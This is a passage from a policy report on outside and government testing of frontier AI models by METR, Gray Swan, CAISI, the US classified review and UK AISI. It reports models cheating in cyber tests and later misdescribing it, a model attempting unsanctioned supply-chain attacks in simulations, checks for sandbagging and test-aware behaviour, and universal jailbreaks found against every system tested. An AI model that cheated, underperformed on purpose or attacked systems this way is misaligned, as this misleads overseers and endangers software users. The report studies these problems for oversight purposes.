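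The United Kingdom's Parliament has had the same problem. The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the full report in November. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

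Byrne's distinction seems right. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to one outside organisation under a confidentiality agreement, so its argument against publication is not by itself a reason to refuse a parliamentary committee the same terms. A committee may be more likely to leak than six embedded evaluators, but Anthropic did not make that argument in its letter.

Outside access can improve what the public knows even with heavy redaction. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators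 in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have known only that the figure was below two.

### Who pays and who grants access

In its October statement, Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. The evaluators meet this standard to very different degrees.

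METR has unusually strict funding rules. It accepts no payment for its evaluations and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources. It does accept free use of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is nevertheless too close to the company. The free use of models is worth a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former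 chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

The social ties are a weakness, and an accounting firm would have to keep people with such ties off the audit. The funding argument is weaker. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR but admits there is no proof. An indirect donor also has much less influence over a result than a client who can end a contract.

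METR's published work also suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. This record is encouraging but not conclusive, because a friendly evaluator might also criticise the reasoning and accept the conclusion.

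Coefficient funds other evaluators more directly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also supported Apollo and SecureBio in their early years. Much of the field therefore shares a funder, even where no developer pays for the work.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is more plainly dependent, since Anthropic pays it directly to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet for this purpose. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team doing the evaluations may worry more about that loss, especially as each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over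 five years.

Access is a harder problem than money because donations can't replace it. Gyges notes that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR has only about 35 employees, six of them at Anthropic, and it has agreed to work inside OpenAI as well. An evaluator in this position has a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict with developers even if it never takes their money. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside scrutiny of AI is less rigorous than that of consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

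### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan publishes scores for new models soon after their release on a public website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, without negotiating over each report. By early December 2026 the site had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. The firm says it publishes every result, and it lets others reuse its charts and data. It keeps the test questions private to keep them out of models' training data.

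Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through public contests, in which people try to make anonymous models break their rules. It has held 19 contests since September 2024, tested 147 models and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the late November contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

| Model | Chemical weapons: attack succeeds | Biological weapons: attack succeeds | Agent cheats on ordinary tasks |
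|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's protections. At 2.9% per attempt, 25 independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one success, if the developer did not block the account first. A skilled attacker who learned from each failure could do better.

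The tracker lets readers easily compare many developers on the same tests, which a report on one company cannot do. But the weapons scores cover only safeguards, not capabilities, and they don't show what happens inside a company before release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point about that arrangement from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Gray Swan can repeat its tests on every new model, but outsiders can't fully check them while the questions are private.

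Evaluators that publish their scores can still have conflicts of interest. Gray Swan sells AI security, and on 2 December it added a result for Nemotron that carries the name of its own product line, Cygnet. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A buyer comparing models should know both facts, though neither suggests that the scores are wrong.

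### Whether companies act on the findings

An outside finding reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on such findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

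Most of the findings did not call for a response from a particular company. The researchers identified 211 that were adverse, were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding.

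They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because the study counts a company that quietly fixes a problem the same as one that ignores it. For example, after the study period, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and reported its weak refusals, and OpenAI then supplied a safer version. If only SecureBio had described that change, the study's rules would have counted it as no response. The sample also leaves out findings that companies received privately, and they may have fixed many of those before release.

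Outsiders usually can't find out from public documents whether a developer has dealt with a dangerous weakness, so a government that reads about one would have to test the model again or ask the developer. Casper and colleagues compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes would make companies' responses more consistent.

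### One evaluator, two governments

Evaluators can also work for governments, which may be able to demand a response. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats for the EU's AI Act, as part of a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI. SecureBio already had a contract for such tests with CAISI in the United States.

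One organisation can do both because each government is buying tests and expertise but keeps decisions about models for itself. A question about growing a virus is equally relevant in Washington and Brussels, and few organisations know enough about both virology and language models to write a good one. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests for the Commission, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats those tests don't cover. It will also measure how human experts perform on the tests and build the infrastructure to run them consistently.

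Sharing a supplier could make the two governments' results easier to compare, particularly if they use the same questions and scores from human experts. It also makes their results less independent. If SecureBio's tests don't cover some step in making a weapon, both governments could miss it, and their agreement that a model is safe would be weaker evidence than it seems.

The overlap extends to the developers. SecureBio helped write Anthropic's virology tasks, reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about biological risk and tested OpenAI's model before release. A developer's system card, an outside review and two government assessments could therefore all depend partly on the judgement of the same few biologists. For a separate opinion, a government would need at least some tests from people who had not worked on the others.

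## United States: the Commerce Department's centre and the classified process

The United States government tests frontier models in two separate ways. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and publishes some of its results. Since the summer of 2026, the government has also run a classified process for models unusually good at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, decides which models belong in it. Companies can decline to take part in either kind of testing.

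### The Commerce Department's centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and the president's AI Action Plan then assigned it to work with leading American developers.

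The centre's access to closed models depends on agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed too, and the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit its current priorities. The agreements cover joint research as well as tests before and after release. Meta was not among the five companies.

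CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That still pays for a lot of automated testing. At UK AISI's average of about $10 for a long attempt, running 71 cyber tasks 20 times each would cost roughly $14,000. The budget probably does more to limit the hiring of staff who understand both weapons and language models, and the number of uplift studies, which need human participants. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

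In its published assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI puts the best American and Chinese models on a single scale of general capability (NIST, 2026). A model 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 200 points stronger would solve it about 44% of the time, and one 400 points stronger would solve it about 71% of the time (odds of 10 to 4). The scale makes it easy to track the gap between the two countries, but it averages over many kinds of task, so a model that is excellent at hacking and ordinary at most other things could look unremarkable.

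CAISI tests hacking ability with Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench. In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, it counts the tasks on which a model reached each milestone towards a working attack. This is more informative than a pass rate, under which a model that fails at the last step scores zero, the same as one that never gets started.

Some of what CAISI measures has little to do with catastrophic risk. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also looks at censorship. Cost and adoption matter to a country that wants the world to use its models, but they don't help determine whether a model is dangerous.

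CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before federal agencies use it. It writes guidance on how to run evaluations, including one document on the statistics of test results and another on monitoring models after release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about protecting computer systems, but one section gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process would measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The framework would let developers show such models to the government early.

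The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, lead this work. NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluating commercial AI. A practical argument for this choice is that the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks, so it presumably knows better than a standards laboratory which capabilities would change what an attacker can do.

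The White House said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but did not publish it. Most public information about its contents comes from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies the next day and described it to reporters.

| | CAISI | Classified process |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreements with five companies | Executive Order 14409 and an unpublished framework |
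| Who decides | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | The NSA director decides which models are covered; officials from several agencies review them |
| Risks | Several, including cyber and biology | Cyber capabilities in the order; undefined "national security risks" in the framework |
| Models | The five companies' models; any open-weight model | Closed models only |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
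| Published results | Some | None required |

It is unclear whether the classified process covers biological weapons or loss of control. The order mentions only cyber capabilities. The framework may be broader, since the description that reached reporters refers to national security risks in general. However, companies apparently received no definition of those risks.

Nuclear risk is a partial exception to this two-part arrangement, because the Energy Department looks after the country's nuclear weapons and has the specialists to judge whether a model's answers about them are dangerous. Its experts have tested models with AI companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the energy secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing.

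### One closed model through the review

Suppose an American company has a closed model that seems very good at hacking. It plans to give the model to some banks and power companies on 1 November and to the public on 1 December.

The company first has to work out whether the government would want to see the model. The benchmark and the threshold are both classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the company can't check the model's score against the threshold itself. It can ask the government, and the framework is meant to allow this while the model is still in development.

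The NSA's director then decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. If the director decides that the model falls below the threshold, the company carries on as before.

If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", in this case the banks and power companies. The window opens on 2 October at the earliest. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, though press reports have often described them as the 30 days before public release. In this example the two dates are a month apart, and the government gets no extra time under the order to test any changes the company makes in November. CAISI could test the later version if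 it has an agreement with the company.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government one week would still comply with the order. Even the full 30 days include only about 21 working days, roughly the minimum the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would be responsible for the result. At the August meeting, companies were also told that they should hand over models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense because test results from an early version may not apply to the final product, but it leaves less time to fix whatever the reviewers find.

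The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let banks, power companies and other likely targets use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before criminals get a similar one. This could be the most useful part of the process, although Ropes & Gray notes that it may also give the chosen firms a commercial advantage.

If the reviewers saw the model break into a copy of a hospital's network, the company could, on paper, still release it on schedule. The order has no rule for what happens after such a finding and sets no level of danger at which a release must wait. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

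In practice, a company deciding whether to volunteer for review would probably negotiate, because the government has other powers and has used them. The order's disclaimer applies only to its section on frontier models and leaves powers under other laws intact. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

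So the framework is voluntary, but that word doesn't fully describe the company's position. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expect the review to become even harder to refuse if most large developers join, because a company that stays out would then look careless. But the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

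### Why an open-weight model falls outside

The executive order doesn't mention open-weight models, but the framework excludes them. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

Much of the process wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download. After release, the government can't limit who uses it, log their activity or choose a few hospitals and banks to have it first. The government could still review an open-weight model before release, while the files are only on the developer's computers. An American company could give the NSA access to those files as easily as a company with a closed model could.

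A Chinese company is very unlikely to hand a model to an American intelligence agency for a classified evaluation, and developers in friendlier countries might hesitate too. Ropes & Gray expects that doing so would raise concerns about national security and control of data in a foreign developer's own country. The exclusion probably makes little difference for Chinese models, because the NSA would not have received them in advance anyway. It matters more when an American company wants to release the parameters of a very capable model, because the NSA could otherwise have reviewed the model first.

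The government can still get advance information about open-weight models by testing closed ones. If the best open models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, as the *Singapore Consensus* estimates, testing the strongest closed models gives a rough idea of what anyone will be able to download within a year. This leaves time to repair software, provided the results reach the people who can repair it.

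CAISI assesses open-weight models after their release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and anyone could get a copy during the 31 days before CAISI published its assessment. CAISI also tested the model's safeguards, but noted that people who run their own copy can bypass them.

### What the centre has published

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays the story from another outlet, which cited several people familiar with the matter. The table compares this with what the centre has released, based mostly on NIST's publication list.

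| When | Event or publication | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Joint test with UK AISI before a model's release | American |
| 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | Chinese |
| Late 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese |
| Spring 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese |
| June 2026 | Reported instruction to stop | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese |
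| Summer 2026 | Joint test with UK AISI | Not named in NIST's list |
| After June 2026 | Evaluation of Kimi K3 | Chinese |
| After 14 August 2026 | Report on GLM-5.3 | Chinese |
| October 2026 | Guidance on incidents during training and testing | None |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guidance on uplift studies | None |

The 2024 test must have been of an American model, because the institute then had agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. Since June 2026, every CAISI report that can be matched to a model has covered a Chinese one. The joint test with UK AISI may be an exception, but its entry, between the two GLM reports, doesn't name a model. NIST's list is also incomplete, because it doesn't include the Kimi K3 evaluation under that name.

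This pattern is older than the reported instruction. The evaluations of particular models that CAISI published in its first year under that name, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, were also about Chinese models. So the instruction may have changed less than the headlines suggested. It may have stopped forthcoming reports on American models or turned an existing habit into a rule.

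The US government reviewed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and had early access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. None of these models has a report under its own name in NIST's list. American models appear in the reports on Chinese models, but only for comparison. These reports therefore show roughly how far GLM-5.2 was behind the American frontier, but not what government testers found when they examined an American model before its release.

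Politics may explain the difference, since reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models serve American interests and reports on American models might not. But part of the difference has an innocent explanation, because CAISI can test a downloaded model without signing an agreement, while a developer that shares an unreleased model will usually want confidentiality. The joint test from 2024 shows that publication is still possible if the developer and the government both want it.

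Congress began asking in August why the reports on the safety of certain systems had suddenly stopped. The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI had published incident guidance three weeks earlier, and its report on GLM-5.3 came out after Congress began asking.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It focuses mainly on "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by doing something significant that nobody told it to do. The advice includes monitoring for and shutting down unexpected activity, checking containment before restarting the agent and notifying the government. This brings loss of control into official guidance, although the executive order's benchmarks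 cover only cyber capabilities. The practices are voluntary, so a company can still choose not to report an incident to anyone.

The November document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft on how to run uplift studies. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Good guidance would help evaluators in every country, but the draft contains no findings about any particular model.

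### Who runs the centre

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the job in April 2026 and was reportedly pushed out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and was in charge when the three new companies signed in May. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI. The Commerce Department has its say in the classified process through this official, who is therefore the formal link between the two routes.

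Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information on 12 October, according to which the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

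The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former officials said that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on unnamed sources and neither establishes that a formal transfer has happened, but both describe a move towards White House oversight. The NSA's director also has to consult Cairncross about which models are covered, so if the accounts are right, Cairncross now has influence over both kinds of government testing.

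Critics worry the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being close to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be true. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director has little practical independence to lose, but scientists in a standards laboratory can probably refuse to change a result more easily than officials who report to the president's advisers.

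President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. As a result, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by mid-October. Nothing suggests that the renaming itself changed what the centre tests.

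### The argument over secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched vulnerabilities or reveal which attacks the NSA considers most valuable. A developer that knows the threshold could also train a model to score just below it. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, as it does for Gray Swan.

Secrecy about results is harder to judge. If officials reported that an unreleased model could break into power stations, foreign intelligence services would know what to steal, and developers may share more with officials who promise to say nothing. But developers often publish such results themselves, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. CAISI has also shown that a result can be published without the attack. Its report on Kimi K3 gives the number of tasks at each milestone but no instructions for reaching them.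 Delaying publication until after the model's release, or until companies have repaired the flaws, would avoid most of the danger.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework, which contains the rules for the review, not the tests. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require the framework to be secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official who offered little justification, saying that if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

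Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Another objection is practical. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies most likely to face review, helped shape the rules by commenting on a draft, but researchers who might have spotted a gap could not see them. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but companies that weren't invited didn't know what the framework contained. The public had no chance to comment, although it usually does when federal agencies set standards.

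The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The classified process may work well. Officials could be finding serious problems and persuading companies to fix them before release, or they could equally be approving models after a quick look, and nobody outside would know which. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars, studies the damage and shares the data with the public. The comparison isn't perfect, because a crash-test result doesn't help anyone attack a car. But the public can at least see that crash tests take place, and Congress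 can ask why a car with a bad score is still on sale.

Secrecy also limits how useful the results are abroad. When the framework was under discussion in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner". A regulator in Brussels or Tokyo can read CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 and repeat much of the work on its own copy of the model. But the same regulator might not even know that an American closed model had gone through the classified review. California's disclosure law may reveal a little about the review, but the description would come from the company, not the government that did the testing.

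## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

The British government tests many of the same American models as CAISI but tells the public much more about them. In 2026 UK AISI published results for named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it has no legal power over either company.

### A research body inside a ministry

The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, a post the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives the institute fairly direct access to the centre of government.

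The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of it. The institute also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project has raised £27 million with partners and supported 60 projects in its first round. The technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and has grown since. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector.

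A state evaluator can also draw on national security information that private testers don't have, as AISI argued after its first year. AISI works closely with the defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects Britain from cyberattacks, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It has also run exercises with national security officials to prepare for new AI capabilities. The United States put an intelligence agency in charge of its classified reviews. In Britain, a civilian research body runs the tests and the security agencies advise it, which probably makes publication easier.

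### Access by agreement

The institute gets its access through voluntary agreements. Adam Beaumont, then its director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each including a commitment to work with the institute. Google DeepMind agreed to a research partnership in late 2025 that includes sharing data, and Microsoft signed an agreement in May 2026 on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The memoranda are part of the government's wider relationship with the companies, so ministers who want investment or services from a developer are also responsible for the people who test its models.

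Developers typically let the institute query a version of their model, sometimes before release. For cyber tests, they often let it switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because they treat it as a trusted partner. But the institute often can't retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, and it didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating in July 2026.

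The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. It also cannot block a release. If it found that a model could help a novice make a weapon, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and the security agencies, and perhaps publish the result, but the developer would still decide whether to launch. In October 2026 the government announced AI security plans that include changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Five weeks later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access as a matter of goodwill.

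### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute's broadest publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. Researchers usually ran each task ten times per model. The tests cover six areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

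The human baselines in biology and chemistry come from people with PhDs or similar experience who answered the same questions as the models. The cyber and software baselines are experts' estimates, which are cheaper but less reliable.

| Test | Human comparison | Early result | Latest result in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | 1 to 3 years' experience | Under 9% solved in late 2023 | 50% |
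| Expert-level cyber tasks | At least 10 years' experience | None solved before 2025 | First model to solve any |
| Software tasks | Over an hour for an expert | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% | About 40% below the experts in 2022 | About 60% above |
| Advice on failed biology experiments | Experts scored 44% | Below the experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above |
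| Simplified self-replication tasks | None | Under 5% solved in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |

The biology percentages are relative to the experts' scores, so a model 60% above a baseline of 38% gets about 61% of the marks, and one 90% above a baseline of 44% gets about 84%. The experts' low scores also show that the questions were hard.

Results were more mixed on tasks closer to laboratory work. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to put them together in the right order. The 4.7-fold increase in odds from the virus-recovery study has a 95% range of 2.8 to 7.9, which is probably wide for a policy decision, though even the low end is a large effect. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no figures for them.

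The length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. Models were still poor at long attacks. In one simulated network with nine stages, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

These figures may all understate what the models can do. One leading model's cyber score rose by nearly 10 percentage points after the institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around it. The institute doesn't do this for every model, but a determined attacker could.

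In its safeguard tests, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a system's protections that works across many harmful requests. The effort required varied widely. For biological requests, an expert took 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. Biology is among the best-defended areas, so this improvement doesn't extend to other kinds of misuse. More capable models were hardly any better protected than weaker ones, which suggests that safeguards depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

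As part of its work on loss of control, the institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. It found no models that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

### What the 2026 tests added

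The cyber figures were out of date within months. By spring 2026 the institute was using 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The first model to solve any expert-level task had appeared only in 2025. In May the institute reported that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than before.

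Models had also improved at long attacks. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, becoming the second model to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed it in 6 of 10, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. These results are strong evidence that both models can complete the simulation. With only ten attempts each, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from 26% to 88% for Mythos, so the gap is weak evidence that Mythos is better.

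AISI also estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In a capture-the-flag task, for instance, a model might search the internet for the answer or attack the testing software. An AI monitor read the records of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The researchers had checked the monitor against examples they found by hand, but it can miss cases, so the reported cheating rates are lower bounds.

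The table compares the cheating rates from *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) with the scores on expert-level tasks. Each model had 475 runs.

| Model | Expert-level cyber tasks solved | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in that comparison | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 9.1% |
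| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 7.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three OpenAI models' rates are close enough that their order may be due to chance. Stronger models did not cheat more. The institute attributes the differences in cheating largely to how each company trains its models, which would mean that companies can reduce it.

When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their reasoning. This matters for every evaluator because a model that passes a test by cheating looks more capable than it is. The institute reads records by hand before publishing a capability score and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results, but evaluators often don't have time for this before a release.

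On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks target software that other people will use. Gooding highlights the same results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI, by contrast, had concluded from its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

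Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average but get worse in a particular case. OpenAI averaged over many situations, while the institute looked at one that had recently gone badly wrong with other models. The institute's result is probably the more useful warning for someone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised on software. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

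### From unnamed models to named reports

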